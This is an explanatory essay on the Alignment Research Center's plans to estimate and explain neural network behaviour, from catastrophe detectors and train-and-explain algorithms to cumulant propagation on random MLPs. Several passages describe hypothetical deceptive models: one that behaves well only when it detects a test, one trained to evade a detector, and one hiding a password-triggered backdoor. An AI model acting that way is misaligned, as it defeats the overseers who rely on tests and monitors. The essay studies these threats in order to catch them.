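Specifying a whole number of days below a hundred takes about seven bits, so the theory takes more bits to write down than it saves on the Moon alone. But a language model has many more facts of this kind, about tides, planets, satellites and thrown balls. If the theory takes 300 bits to state and saves seven bits on each of 500 such facts, finding it shortens the explanation by 3,200 bits.

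Yet those 3,200 bits don't help anyone predict this model, because it stores the numbers separately and answers questions about the Moon from what it has stored about the Moon. Finding the connection could also take enormous effort. People knew for thousands of years that apples fall and how long a month lasts before anyone connected the two. A search that used up its resources this way might never get to anything dangerous.

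ARC could subtract points for the compute that each discovery takes. The search would then skip Newton, but it would also skip anything else that is hard to find, which might include a well-hidden plan to deceive.

### Explaining only what the model knows

Another way to exclude Newton is to explain only what the model learned in training. This would limit the compute needed for the explanation, at least in principle, since the model learned all of it with a known amount of compute.

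It is hard to say what knowledge a model contains, as Matolcsi objected using the example of the network that finds the second-largest number. Asking the model questions wouldn't be enough to find out, because a model that gives correct orbits for imaginary moons might contain a theory of gravity or just a very large table.

Examining the network's internals is more promising. One could change the weights that determine how fast apples fall and check whether the predictions about the Moon change too. If they do, the model uses a shared mechanism for both, and an explanation should include it. This test makes sense for a network of any size, and we can describe it without saying what the network "knows". But it only detects structure, and a large network has a lot of harmless structure.

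Limiting the search to facts the model represents could also exclude too much. An accident of training might cause a model to write worse code for one group of customers without the model representing this anywhere, and the developer would still want to find out.

### Working backwards from a catastrophe

ARC's other proposal started from the outcomes people want to prevent. In the second half of 2024, most of ARC's theoretical work relied on a trustworthy catastrophe detector, C. If C ran as fast as the model, the developer could block every action C flagged, and nobody would need an explanation. So ARC assumed that C was reliable but too slow to run on every request.

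A developer might be able to build the detector from a weaker, trusted model T and use it to check a stronger, untrusted model U. With enough time to write out its reasoning, T might judge U's quick decisions correctly. Matolcsi points out that nobody knows how much ability the extra time adds. He also asks whether T would stay trustworthy through a very long discussion among copies of itself. ARC mostly treated the detector as an intermediate step and hoped to do without it later.

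The detector may not have to be very good. Xu, in *All of Mark Xu's Comments + Replies*, agreed that it must be reasonably robust, but thought that a one-in-a-million chance of catching any particular catastrophe would be fine. This makes sense if the estimator can handle very small probabilities, because then

Pr(catastrophe) ≤ Pr(alarm) / 10⁻⁶.

If training lowers the true alarm rate to 10⁻¹⁵, catastrophes happen at most once in a billion cases. The calculation fails for any catastrophe that C has no chance of catching, and training a model against C tends to select for exactly those. For models clever enough to fool C, the Alignment Research Center proposes adding an anomaly detector A, which returns 1 when an output looks harmless for an unusual reason. Training would then lower the average of

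max{C(M(x)), A(x)},

so that the model has to avoid both kinds of alarm. This relies on anomaly detection, which ARC has mostly set aside.

ARC would treat U and C as one long computation and look for the reason it almost never ends in an alarm. It would spend its budget on the parts of U that affect C's verdict and leave the apples and the Moon for later. But ARC had no method for tracing the verdict back through C to those parts. Matolcsi didn't think having C brought the team much closer to solving the allocation problem.

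Ordinary gradient descent traces a result back to the weights that produced it by calculating how a small change to each weight would change the loss. If C returns 0 on every input anyone has tried, and still returns 0 after any small change to U, every weight looks equally irrelevant. C could instead return a probability, which small changes to U could raise or lower. But someone would still need to know which features of U's output lowered that probability and why, so they would have to explain C as well.

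C would also be hard to analyse because it reasons in writing. In an exchange with Xu, the AI safety researcher Fabien Roger pointed out that a model picks one word at a time, and that always taking the most likely word is an all-or-nothing step. An estimator that works layer by layer would have to go through the whole network again for each word. For a detector with 60 layers that writes 10,000 words, that means 600,000 steps instead of 60. A useful detector must also notice warning signs and sometimes dismiss them after careful reasoning. Roger doubted that anyone could use this method to show that the reasoning always ended in "no catastrophe". Xu thought the extra difficulty was probably not that bad, because estimating even a single pass through a network already requires handling abstract concepts. Xu may be right, but this argument mainly suggests that even a single pass is very hard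 to estimate.

Finally, the detector has nothing to evaluate during pretraining, when the model only learns to predict text. ARC proposed explaining why the model predicts text well, in terms general enough to be turned into an explanation of any particular behaviour later. The search would therefore have to run without the detector while the model is learning about apples and the Moon.

### The comparison with gradient descent

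The reader who defended the plan compared it to training, which also has an allocation problem, and described training as Bayesian selection among possible settings of the weights. In this account, training starts with a prior that favours some settings, and each piece of data shifts the choice towards settings that predict that data.

According to this argument, the network's design and gradient descent together implicitly set how likely each fact is to become an axiom, something the model takes as basic. If the loss for explanations matched those probabilities, the explanation would have the same axioms as the model, and these would not include deception.

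Matolcsi replied that a rough preference for simple models that fit the data explains why training solves its own version of the problem, but that this preference doesn't necessarily get rid of scheming. He couldn't see what preference would make the search explain scheming, which neither improves performance nor simplifies anything, and still skip everything else that doesn't affect performance.

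A model might have an internal switch that turns on good behaviour whenever the model detects a test. On the training data the switch is always on. An explanation could use one bit to record that the switch is on, or it could describe how the switch works, which might take a million bits. Both explanations give the right estimate for every training input, so a loss that imitates training would favour the shorter one. But the shorter one omits what the developer needs to know, which is that the good behaviour depends on the model detecting a test.

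The defence works only if the explanation is not allowed to take the switch's position as given. ARC's current rules forbid this because they require every computation to be explained, and the position results from a computation on the weights. When Matolcsi was writing, ARC had no clear reason to forbid it. ARC now has a partial answer to him, but it comes from that requirement and depends little on the comparison with training.

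### One explanation for the whole network

In 2026 ARC said that it no longer seemed to need anything like capacity allocation. It replaced the single estimator with a family,

Gₘ(X | π),

where X is the quantity to estimate and m is the computing budget. If X is random, like the average output of a network with random weights, then π can be empty and the estimate improves as m grows. If X comes from a trained network, π describes the network's structure, and Gₘ should then do as well as it would on a random one. ARC hopes that one π, about as large as the network, will work for typical questions about it.

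The search would build π to describe the whole network, so nobody would have to choose the important behaviours in advance. π would leave out unstructured detail, and Gₘ would work through as much of that detail as m allowed. In the discussion under *Returning to ARC*, ARC describes its goal as an "exhaustive fine-grained understanding". As networks grow, it expects to use more compute rather than drop detail.

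The Alignment Research Center gives an example of what π might contain. Suppose the estimator describes each layer by the correlations between its neurons. A layer of 10,000 neurons has about 50 million pairs, which may already be too many for a small m, so π could list the pairs worth tracking. It could also list important relations among three neurons at a time. The layer has about 167 billion triples, while the table of weights between two layers of this size has 100 million entries, so an explanation as large as that table could list at most one triple in about 1,700.

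So the search still has to select what goes into π, but by a different standard. A triple of neurons belongs in π if the estimate is wrong when the estimator assumes the three are unrelated, which can be checked without judging what is dangerous. Newton's theory doesn't belong in π if the network never learned it.

ARC also has an argument that a π of this size is large enough: a network with much more independent structure than it has weights would be an outrageous coincidence. We can make this roughly precise by counting. A trillion 16-bit weights can take 2^(16 trillion) different settings. If a random setting has some particular collection of regularities with probability 2⁻ˢ, then the expected number of settings that have it is

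2^(16 trillion − S),

which is less than one when S is above 16 trillion. So, apart from the bits needed to describe the collection, a network can hold at most about 16 trillion bits of surprise. This limits how much there is to explain, but an explanation could still be far longer than the surprise it accounts for. To rule that out, ARC needs the no-coincidence principle.

Part of the improvement comes from a larger compute budget. The older plan allowed a small percentage of the training compute, while in 2025 ARC called a search that uses as much compute as training "a small price to pay" for avoiding catastrophe. A search with ten or a hundred times the compute doesn't have to be as selective.

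### Rare mechanisms and specific questions

Typical questions may not involve the dangerous part of a network. The matching sampling principle averages over contexts, so it can hold even if the estimator fails in rare ones. If leaving a mechanism out of π makes the estimator completely wrong in one context in a billion, and the outputs elsewhere are split evenly between 0 and 1, the omission violates the principle only once the time limit allows about 250 million runs per question.

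In theory, the principle covers this case, because a single π has to work for every ε, however small. But ARC hopes to find π by gradient descent, which needs a score that can be calculated. If developers can test π only at budgets of a million runs, leaving out the mechanism will hardly change the score. An explanation with a limited length would then lose its rarest parts first, which is the same allocation problem as before. ARC's main protection is to add each piece of structure as training creates it, before assessing how often it matters.

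ARC also allows for atypical questions. A very specific question of n bits may need up to about n more bits of explanation. For a question about one prompt of 1,000 words from a vocabulary of 50,000, n is about 15,600, which is negligible next to the 16 trillion bits for explaining the network. But a question about catastrophes has to include a definition of one. If that definition is the detector C, and C contains a model with 100 billion 16-bit weights, the question is 1.6 trillion bits long, and the extra explanation could be a tenth as large as the one for the network. Using C this way avoids having to trace its verdict back through U, but ARC would have to explain C in full.

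The allowance covers the length of the extra explanation, but the explanation still has to be found, and even 300 bits can take more values than any search could try. For C, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) could build the explanation while training C's own models. Some questions also come from a search. ARC proposes to train a model against inputs that an optimizer selects to make catastrophes more likely, and it could try to build the extra explanation alongside that optimizer. When a person thinks of the question, there is no training or search to build the explanation alongside, but π may already be sufficient if the question is simple enough.

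### Choosing which facts about the data to learn

ARC accepts that one allocation problem remains, deciding which facts about the data to model. It plans to learn these facts, including those about the apples and the Moon, by prediction, as the model does.

The comparison with gradient descent works much better here than it did for deception, because the explanation and the model have nearly the same task of predicting the same data with limited capacity. If gradient descent didn't find Newton's theory when it trained the model, a similar process with a similar budget probably won't use up that budget looking for it.

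The match is least certain for rare facts. Suppose a fact helps in one in ten million documents and saves ten bits each time, while a punctuation habit helps in one in a hundred and saves a tenth of a bit. On average, the fact saves a millionth of a bit per document and the habit saves a thousandth, so a learner with limited capacity will keep the habit over the fact. The same is true of the model, but two learners with the same loss can still keep different rare facts.

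That difference could be serious if the rare fact is how a certain company formats its safety tests. A model that has learned the format can behave differently on those tests. If the explanation's description of the data doesn't distinguish them from ordinary requests, the estimator may badly misjudge how often the model will misbehave in real use. More data would help only if the explanation also had enough capacity to represent the fact.

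Winer suggests adding each new fact to the explanation as the model learns it, which would avoid relying on two separate learners to make the same choices. Writing for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), he says that ARC has spent very little time thinking concretely about real data, though he now sees the topic as a series of bounded technical questions that ARC hasn't got around to.

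## Finding the explanation while the network trains

Even a short explanation can be practically impossible to find. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes in well under a millisecond, but nobody has published a practical way to recover them from the product. The two factors fully explain why the product isn't prime, and anyone can check them. Whoever multiplied the primes had that explanation from the start. ARC hopes to be in the same position with neural networks by building the explanation π while the network trains.

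The no-coincidence principle covers only whether explanations exist, and Christiano considers finding them the riskier bet. In *Returning to ARC*, he points out that mathematicians have discovered and reliably explained thousands of phenomena by hand. Gradient descent now discovers much more complicated ones, so he hopes it could also explain them if researchers knew how to set up the search. The history of mathematics is weaker evidence for this hope than for the existence of explanations, because explaining a pattern often took far longer than noticing it. Chebyshev noticed a bias in the primes in 1853, but mathematicians didn't work out how often it holds until 1994.

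### Searching for both at once

Christiano set out the case for optimism in a 2022 post for ARC. If an explanation never needs more parameters than the network, then explaining why the language model GPT-3 tends to use "happy" and "smile" together would take at most 175 billion parameters, the number GPT-3 has. No person could read an explanation that large, but a search capable of finding the network's parameters might find the explanation in about the same time.

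The argument is simplest for blind guessing. Finding a network that takes 20 bits to specify requires about a million guesses, and so does finding a 20-bit explanation, provided a program can check each guess. Christiano then considered local search, which tries small random changes and keeps those that lower the loss. Here the explanation must be updated at every step. If a useful change to the network takes 10 bits to specify, the search finds it after about a thousand tries. A 10-bit update to the explanation also takes about a thousand tries, but a 40-bit update would take about a trillion. Gradient descent is harder to analyse because it calculates its changes instead of guessing them. Christiano thought it very plausible that an argument for local search would extend to gradient descent.

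The plan therefore depends on whether small changes to a network require only small updates to its explanation. The circuit with mirrored halves shows why timing could matter. A search that had only the finished circuit gained almost nothing from its first correct step, but it could have recorded each mirrored gate as it appeared if it had run while someone was building the second half.

Christiano also gave a counterexample to his assumption about size. In the Game of Life, every cell of an endless grid is alive or dead, and a fixed rule determines each cell's next state from its current state and those of its eight neighbours. The rule takes perhaps 200 bits to write down, but explaining something that happens on the grid may require describing a particular pattern of 250 cells.

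ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* works through a smaller case. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that moves one cell diagonally every four steps. Two sensors, A and B, are 25 cells apart on a diagonal, and each fires when it detects a live cell, which happens on 0.1% of steps. If they were independent, B would fire 100 steps after A on 0.0001% of steps, but in the example this happens on 0.01% of steps because gliders travel from A to B. A random starting grid contains a glider at about 0.004% of positions, and a glider that passes A and meets no obstacle reaches B exactly 100 steps later. Including gliders raises the estimate from 0.0001% to about 0.004%, which is much closer but still too low.

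Gliders aren't in the rules, but they can affect the sensors only if they keep appearing on random grids. A search that uses as much compute to examine random grids as the model uses to simulate them will find gliders about as quickly as the model produces them. Christiano concluded that finding an explanation might never take more compute than finding and running the model. He called this plausible, but had neither a proof nor a clear counterexample.

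His answer works for patterns that appear often. A mechanism that is active on one input in a trillion would almost never appear while a search was running the network, so the search would have to detect it as training put it into the weights. For rare dangers, then, his answer depends entirely on the step-by-step argument. If that argument fails, other interpretability researchers have a problem too, because an explanation that people can understand is usually harder to find than an explanation of any kind.

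### Two ways to pass the same test

A search might also find a mechanism without finding a way to distinguish it from another. The hardest example in ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* is the Fermat test for primes, which picks a random a below the number n being tested and checks whether aⁿ leaves the remainder a when divided by n. Every prime passes for every a, but so do a few other numbers, called Carmichael numbers. The smallest is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17, which passes because subtracting 1 from each prime factor gives 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560.

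Better tests can separate the two cases. Dividing 2⁵⁶⁰ by 561 leaves a remainder of 1, as it would if 561 were prime. But 2¹⁴⁰ leaves 67, and 67² also leaves 1. When the divisor is prime, a square leaves 1 only if the number squared leaves 1 or −1, so 561 can't be prime. Mathematicians found tests like this in the 1970s, long after the Fermat test. The better tests are somewhat more complicated, and nobody knows an automatic way to derive them from the Fermat test. Gradient descent might therefore find the Fermat test and miss the others.

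If "prime" stands for a safe diamond and "Carmichael number" for a tampered camera, a network could predict reassuring pictures in both cases with no efficient way to tell which case it was in. Even perfectly labelled examples wouldn't help, because there would be no efficient test for training to find. Christiano knew of no actual pair of clearly different mechanisms that lacked a known efficient test to tell them apart. Even so, he gave only about a 20% chance that some formal version of "different mechanisms can always be distinguished" is both true and strong enough to rule out tampering. This problem threatens anomaly detection more directly than probability estimation, because an estimator can count all the numbers that pass without sorting them by why they pass.

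### The train-and-explain principle

The basic matching sampling principle says nothing about where π comes from. In 2025 the Alignment Research Center added a "train and explain" version, in which an algorithm has to produce it. Training starts from a random seed s, which fixes the starting weights and the random choice of examples at each step. Anyone with the training program and the seed can repeat the run. An explaining algorithm receives the same seed. Write θ(s) for the weights that training produces and π(s) for the explanation. The principle says that for every network design there is an estimator G, such that for every training algorithm there is an explaining algorithm that meets these conditions for every ε:

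- The explaining algorithm takes no longer than some fixed multiple of the training time.
- G is mechanistic and keeps to the same time limit as in the basic principle.
- E_{c,s}[(G(θ(s), π(s), c, ε) − E_x[M_{θ(s)}(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_{c,s}[Var_x[M_{θ(s)}(c, x)]].

With the seed, the explaining algorithm can follow the whole training run and add to π as the weights change. If it takes as long as training, it doubles the total computing time, but "some fixed multiple" could also mean ten or a hundred times as long as training. The principle is about finding π, but it states only that a suitable explaining algorithm exists. Someone would still have to design that algorithm, though once per training method instead of once per network.

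If both algorithms have unlimited time, this reduces to the basic principle, because training can pick the weights that are hardest to explain and the explaining algorithm can pick the most helpful π. If training only returns random weights, the explaining algorithm has no time for any substantial computation, and π can be empty. Between these extremes, ARC expects that for any limit on training's time or memory, some explaining algorithm can find a suitable π within the same limit. In ARC's two-layer test case, the explaining algorithm would read the full transcript of gradient descent.

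The error is now an average over seeds as well as contexts, so the explaining algorithm may fail on a few training runs. A developer could probably accept that, unless those runs were the ones that produced deceptive models.

### Trusting the record of training

Because the explaining algorithm follows the training run, G can also rely on claims in π that it can't check, such as the claim that training kept the strangest of many random networks. Suppose the average outputs of random networks are close to 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.01, and training keeps the network with the highest average out of a million. That average will be about 0.549. From the weights alone, G can initially estimate only 0.5. But the explaining algorithm has followed the selection and can record it in π, so G can raise its estimate.

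This slightly changes what belongs in π. It should omit details that arose by chance but mention any oddity that training selected for. G doesn't need to verify such claims, because the train-and-explain principle guarantees accuracy on average over seeds. That guarantee is enough for a developer who ran both algorithms, but a regulator who received only the weights and π would have to repeat the training run or trust the developer's records.

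### What finished weights can hide

ARC wouldn't need to follow training if an algorithm could read all the structure from the finished weights. Cryptography suggests that no efficient algorithm can do this for every network. Most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling a program's code without changing what it does, is possible. If two programs of the same size give the same output on every input, no efficient algorithm can tell their scrambled versions apart.

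Winer, writing for the Alignment Research Center, describes the guarantee more strongly, as hiding everything except the program's inputs and outputs. Cryptographers proved in 2001 that no method can hide that much for every program, but the weaker guarantee is enough to hide harmful behavior. For example, someone could add a rule that makes a network misbehave when the input contains a secret, randomly chosen 256-bit password, and then scramble the network. An inspector with a realistic amount of computing power couldn't tell this network from a scrambled one without the rule, but someone who had watched the rule being added would know it was there.

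This argument shows that structure can be hidden in some networks, not that it is hidden in trained ones. Known obfuscation methods make programs enormously larger, and there is no evidence that gradient descent does anything similar. For ordinary training, Winer seems to go too far in writing that cryptographic arguments suggest it would be completely infeasible to extract from the finished weights everything a model has learned.

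ARC's better reason to prepare for the worst case is that it wants developers to train models against the estimator. If the estimator misses some kinds of structure, training against it rewards the model for putting its dangerous behaviour there. An explanation built during training has a better chance of including the new structure, because the explaining algorithm follows the changes that create it. This helps only if nothing is hidden in the weights when the run starts. If a developer begins with weights that someone else has scrambled, following the rest of the training won't reveal how they work.

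### Models that already exist

An ordinary old model causes a similar problem. Matolcsi imagines that ARC finishes its method and takes it to an AI company. The company replies that it no longer trains models from scratch and only further trains a base model from 2024. As he understood ARC's position, this could make the plan fail, and ARC might have to ask the company to train a new model.

Keeping a full record just in case would be expensive. One copy of a trillion 16-bit weights takes two terabytes, so saving every step of a 500,000-step run would take a million terabytes. A company that kept the seed, the data and the software could repeat the run instead. It would then pay for training twice and for the explanation once, or three times the original cost instead of two. Small rounding differences between computers can also make the repeated run produce a different network, and the explanation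 would then be of that network instead of the original. The company could deploy the new network, but it would have to test it again and might lose abilities that users relied on.

Explaining only the additional training would take less work, but π would then describe changes to mechanisms that it doesn't explain.

### What to explain during pretraining

For a language model, the explaining algorithm has to start during pretraining. ARC's older plan was to explain the model's text predictions first and adapt that explanation to specific behaviours later. ARC argued by analogy that, because a fairly small amount of further training can turn a pretrained model's general abilities into specific ones, an explanation of those general abilities might be just as easy to adapt. Matolcsi accepted that this was possible in theory but found the prospect "very daunting".

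A pretrained model can write as an honest adviser or as a swindler, because its training text contains both. Later training may make the honest adviser the default. The developer needs only the behaviour to change, but π also has to record what now chooses between the two, which the analogy leaves out. For example, if the model writes as the honest adviser only when it detects a test, π has to contain the mechanism that detects tests.

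ARC's 2026 plan is to explain the whole network, so π would already cover both the adviser and the swindler. Researchers would not have to choose what to explain during pretraining, but π would have to include many mechanisms that later training never uses.

Winer wants π to include facts about the world and also rules of thumb, such as which moves in Go deserve attention in a certain kind of position. Some people ask whether ARC would in effect be training a second model known to be honest, and Winer thinks this is loosely correct. He expects developers, for economic reasons, to use the mechanistic model to align an ordinary neural network and then deploy that network.

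### Writing the structure down

An algorithm that follows training also needs a format for what it finds. Winer's best guess is some form of compression based on Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that prints a given string of symbols. A tiny program can print a million zeros, but printing a typical random string of a million bits takes a program of about a million bits.

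Any strange property makes a string compressible. For example, if 60% of the bits in a million-bit string are ones, a program can store that proportion and the string's position in a list of all such strings. This takes about 971,000 bits, a saving of 29,000. The same reasoning applies to the weights of a network with some surprising behaviour.

Kolmogorov complexity doesn't measure structure, however, because it is highest for random strings, which have none. A related measure, sophistication, counts only the non-random part of the description. It is roughly the length of the shortest program that specifies a set in which the string is a typical member. For the string with 60% ones, the set is "million-bit strings with 60% ones", which takes a few dozen bits to specify. The remaining 971,000 bits only identify the string within that set.

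This is close to what ARC wants π to do. A trained network is very unusual among networks with random weights, but it may be typical of some narrower family. If π describes that family, G can estimate the network's behaviour as it would for a random member of it.

Both measures allow the program unlimited time, so they are impossible to compute in general, and the program is sometimes useless as an explanation. Winer's example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, which learned by playing against itself and had no training data. A short program containing the rules of the games, the learning method and the random seed would reproduce all of its weights. That program determines everything about AlphaZero, but using it to learn anything about the system means repeating the training. Winer suggests that π might be a series of programs, starting with the short, slow one, with each later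 program longer and faster than the last. Language models have no equally short starting point, because the program would have to include the training text. Ten trillion words, even compressed to three bits each, take more space than a trillion 16-bit weights, so ARC would have to treat the text as given.

Neyman, writing for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), outlines a more definite version. A program is efficiently compressible if a significantly shorter program can rebuild it in time proportional to its length. ARC would first look for an estimator that needs no explanation and works on every program that isn't efficiently compressible. For the other programs, the explanation π would be the compressed version. G would check that π rebuilds the original, then apply the first estimator to π.

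The hope is that any structure that can mislead an estimator also allows efficient compression. The unlucky random network seems to be an exception. Describing it as the most extreme of a million saves at most about 20 bits, and rebuilding it from that description requires repeating the whole search. It therefore can't be compressed efficiently, yet its average output is nearly five standard deviations from the default estimate. Neyman was also unsure whether an explaining algorithm could find the compressed version while the network trains, though he thought the idea was worth exploring.

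Winer calls many of his own thoughts on this part of the plan "half-baked", and says this is because ARC lacks a fully understood example. ARC has no complete list of the types of structure, no good way to encode them and no full account of what G should do with them. He suspects a connection between following a network's training and finding short programs that would produce the network, but says ARC doesn't fully understand it.

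### How hard it is to find circuits

A circuit is a simpler kind of explanation. It is a subset of a network's neurons that can reproduce some behaviour without the rest. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved that finding a circuit below a given size in an already trained MLP is NP-hard, even if the circuit has to match the network on only one input. So no algorithm can be fast on every network unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. The problem remains hard when the network has few layers, and approximating the smallest circuit is hard too. Requiring a match on every possible input makes the task harder still.

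Adolfi and colleagues also showed that it is easier to find a quasi-minimal circuit, which needs only one known neuron whose removal breaks it. The method is to switch neurons off in a fixed order. The output is right with none off and wrong with all off, so at some point switching off a single neuron turns it from right to wrong. Repeatedly halving the range finds such a point among a million neurons in about 20 checks, although the remaining circuit may contain many useless neurons.

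*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) showed that a more thorough search takes longer. The number of checks needed to make sure that no single component can be removed may grow with the square of the network's size, up to about a trillion for a million components. Even then, the circuit may be larger than necessary. In one of the paper's examples, three components output x₂, x₁ and x₁, and the network combines them by exclusive or, which returns 1 when an odd number of them are 1. The two copies of x₁ cancel, so the result is x₂. Removing any one component changes the result, but removing both copies of x₁ does not.

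Each check can also take a lot of computation. Hadad and colleagues used formal verification to prove that circuits in image networks matched the full network across continuous ranges of inputs. Circuits chosen by testing them on sample inputs could stop matching after tiny changes to the input.

A problem that is NP-hard in the worst case might be easier on trained networks. Adolfi and colleagues allow for this but think the evidence so far is against it, because practical methods often find circuits that are unfaithful or larger than necessary. In an experiment described in *Certified Circuits* (2026), the circuits changed markedly when researchers paraphrased the prompts used to define a behaviour. These results show that current methods are unreliable, but they are weak evidence that the problem is hard on trained networks, because the methods may be poor or a network may have several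 circuits for the same behaviour.

Training a network is also hard in the worst case. In the late 1980s, Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that deciding whether any weights fit a given set of examples is NP-hard even for a network of three neurons, yet gradient descent routinely trains enormous networks. NP-hard problems can also have practical solvers, and Adolfi and colleagues suggest using some of them to find circuits that have to match the network only on known inputs.

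These results are less relevant to ARC's task than they first appear. ARC doesn't need the smallest circuit, and π may be as large as the network. Adolfi and colleagues also assume that the search starts from the finished weights, whereas ARC's explaining algorithm would have access to every change made to the weights during training.

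## A test on networks with random weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) began with untrained networks. Their weights are random and contain no learned structure, so the explanation π can be empty. Every trained network also starts with random weights, so a method that follows training from its first step needs an accurate estimate for the untrained network.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, by Wilson Wu and colleagues at ARC, deals with MLPs with n neurons in every layer. Each weight is drawn at random from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/n. The task is to estimate a particular network's average output from its weights, without running it, when the inputs are n independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. This average usually isn't zero, although it would be if it were also averaged over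 all possible weights, because each weight in the last layer is as likely to be positive as negative.

### Following a distribution through the layers

The method is cumulant propagation, which ARC first described in 2022. It summarizes the whole distribution of inputs using cumulants and calculates how each layer changes them. First-order cumulants are the means of the neurons, and second-order ones are their variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order are all zero for a bell curve, so they measure how far the distribution departs from one. The user chooses a maximum order K, and the algorithm ignores nearly everything above it.

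The inputs are easy to summarize, since every mean is 0, every variance is 1 and all other cumulants are 0. Multiplying by a table of weights W is also easy, because cumulants of weighted sums follow an exact rule. If h are the activations going in and z the sums coming out, then

Cov(zᵢ, zⱼ) = Σₐ Σ_b Wᵢₐ Wⱼ_b Cov(hₐ, h_b),

and the rule for third-order cumulants is the same with three weights in each term.

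The activation function φ is harder, because it bends the distribution. Take a ReLU neuron that receives two of the inputs with weights 0.6 and 0.8, so that z = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂. Its mean is 0 and its variance is 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. The algorithm replaces ReLU with a Hermite expansion, a series of polynomials chosen to fit best where a bell curve with this mean and variance puts most of its weight. Here the series begins

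ReLU(z) ≈ 0.399 + 0.5 z + 0.199 (z² − 1).

Every term after the first averages zero over the bell curve, so the neuron's mean activation is 0.399, or exactly 1/√(2π).

The other coefficients determine how the neuron varies together with others. If a second neuron has the same mean and variance, and its z has correlation ρ with the first, the covariance of the two activations is

0.25 ρ + 0.080 ρ² + 0.007 ρ⁴ + …

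In a random network 256 neurons wide, two neurons typically have a correlation of about 1/√256, or 0.06. The first term is then about 0.016 and the second about 0.0003, so dropping everything after the first term changes the covariance by only 2%. The change is smaller in wider networks.

From the second layer on, the distribution of z is not exactly a bell curve, because z is a sum of activations whose distributions ReLU has changed. It stays close to a bell curve because the sum has many terms and they are only weakly related. The third and higher cumulants correct for the difference. The algorithm repeats the two steps for each layer and returns the means it calculates for the output.

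### When the same neuron appears twice

This simple version fails because it underestimates a neuron's variance. The variance is the neuron's covariance with itself, so ρ is 1 and the first term of the series gives 0.25. The true variance is the average of ReLU(z)² minus the square of the mean, or 0.5 − 0.159 = 0.341. The estimate is 27% too low, and making the network wider doesn't reduce the error.

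A neuron in the next layer adds up many of these activations, so the estimated variance of its input is also about 27% too low. If that input averages zero, the neuron's estimated mean after ReLU is 14% too low. The same kind of error occurs at higher orders whenever a neuron appears more than once in a cumulant.

Wilson Wu and colleagues' repair is to expand the powers of φ as well as φ itself. For the neuron above, ReLU(z)² averages exactly 1/2 over the bell curve, which gives the right variance immediately. For a third-order cumulant in which neuron 1 appears twice, the algorithm treats h₁² as a separate quantity, works out its covariance with h₂, and converts the result:

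κ(h₁, h₁, h₂) = Cov(h₁², h₂) − 2 E[h₁] Cov(h₁, h₂).

The researchers call quantities like Cov(h₁², h₂) power cumulants. When K is odd, the algorithm also tracks one extra number from the next order. With K = 1, for example, it tracks the means and the average variance of each layer.

They checked that the repairs mattered by removing them. On networks with four hidden layers, the squared error of the full algorithm fell in proportion to 1/nᴷ once the networks were wide enough. Without the repairs, the error levelled off as the networks got wider.

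### Time and accuracy

Sampling needs 1/ε² runs to reach a squared error of about ε², and each run takes about n² multiplications, for a total of n²/ε². Wilson Wu and colleagues proved that cumulant propagation can match this for any fixed depth. They then found a more compact way to store the cumulants of order three and above, which reduces the time to

n/ε².

For a network 1,000 neurons wide and ε = 0.001, that is about 10⁹ operations instead of 10¹², leaving out constant factors.

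When K = 2, updating a full table of covariances takes about as much computation as running the network on a number of inputs proportional to n. For large n, the squared error is about 1/n². Sampling would need about n² runs, and therefore more computation, to reach the same error.

The theorem guarantees accuracy only on average over random weights, so the method can be less accurate on individual networks. The faster time applies only when ε² is no larger than about 1/n², and ε may not shrink faster than every power of 1/n. The proof also requires φ to be a polynomial, so it doesn't cover ReLU, although the researchers believe more work would extend it that far. Since the constant factors depend on depth, the theorem doesn't determine how wide a network has to be before the method is faster.

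They tested ReLU networks up to 256 neurons wide with 2 to 12 hidden layers, using five sets of random weights for each size. They measured the true averages with 2³⁴ samples, about 17 billion, and counted arithmetic operations instead of seconds. At width 256, the compact versions did about 1,000 times better than sampling with 2 hidden layers and 10 to 100 times better with 4. With 8 hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4. Results were similar with GELU and tanh activations.

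The thousandfold gain is still large when compared with that of quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads its inputs more evenly than chance would. The researchers tried that method too, and it beat plain sampling by a factor of only 1 to 10. But the new method's advantage is that it needs fewer arithmetic operations, and it often takes longer to run than sampling. According to Hilton, this is because ARC made no serious attempt to optimize it for real hardware.

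The loss at 8 layers fits the researchers' conjecture that the squared error grows like (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers. When K is 4, going from 4 layers to 8 would multiply the squared error by 16, while sampling's error doesn't grow with depth. The computation needed for the compact version also grows with the square of the depth.

If the conjecture is right, depth isn't a problem as long as the network is also very wide. The network with 2 hidden layers and 256 neurons per layer has a ratio of depth to width of about 0.008, and so does GPT-3, which has 96 layers of width 12,288. This is mildly encouraging for large models, though GPT-3 is a trained transformer and the conjecture is about MLPs with random weights.

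### Rare outputs

For the next test, the researchers replaced the last ReLU with a step that returns 1 when a neuron's input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability of a rare event. They used networks of width 256 with four hidden layers, counting the step as the last, and set K to 3, which takes about as much compute as running the network on 5,695 inputs.

Estimating a probability from 5,695 samples is less accurate than guessing zero if the probability is below about 1 in 5,695. Cumulant propagation had a relative error below 30% for probabilities 100 times smaller than that, around two in a million. Sampling would need about six million samples to be as accurate. Cumulant propagation still beat every alternative tested until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1 in 5,695. Hilton writes a little more cautiously in a summary that the method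 "sometimes" achieves the 30%.

This is the result closest to ARC's purpose, but rare events in random networks are unusually simple. A neuron's input exceeds 3 because many small contributions happen to have the same sign, and the low-order cumulants describe that well. In a trained network, such a large input could have a different cause.

Suppose that a neuron's input normally follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.6, but that on one network input in a million a hidden mechanism drives it to 10. The true probability that the neuron's input exceeds 3 is about 1.3 in a million. Correcting a bell curve with the exact mean, variance and third cumulant gives an estimate of about 0.3 in a million, because the mechanism acts too rarely to change those numbers much. The estimate is about a quarter of the true probability, and it misses the mechanism, which a developer would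 want to know about.

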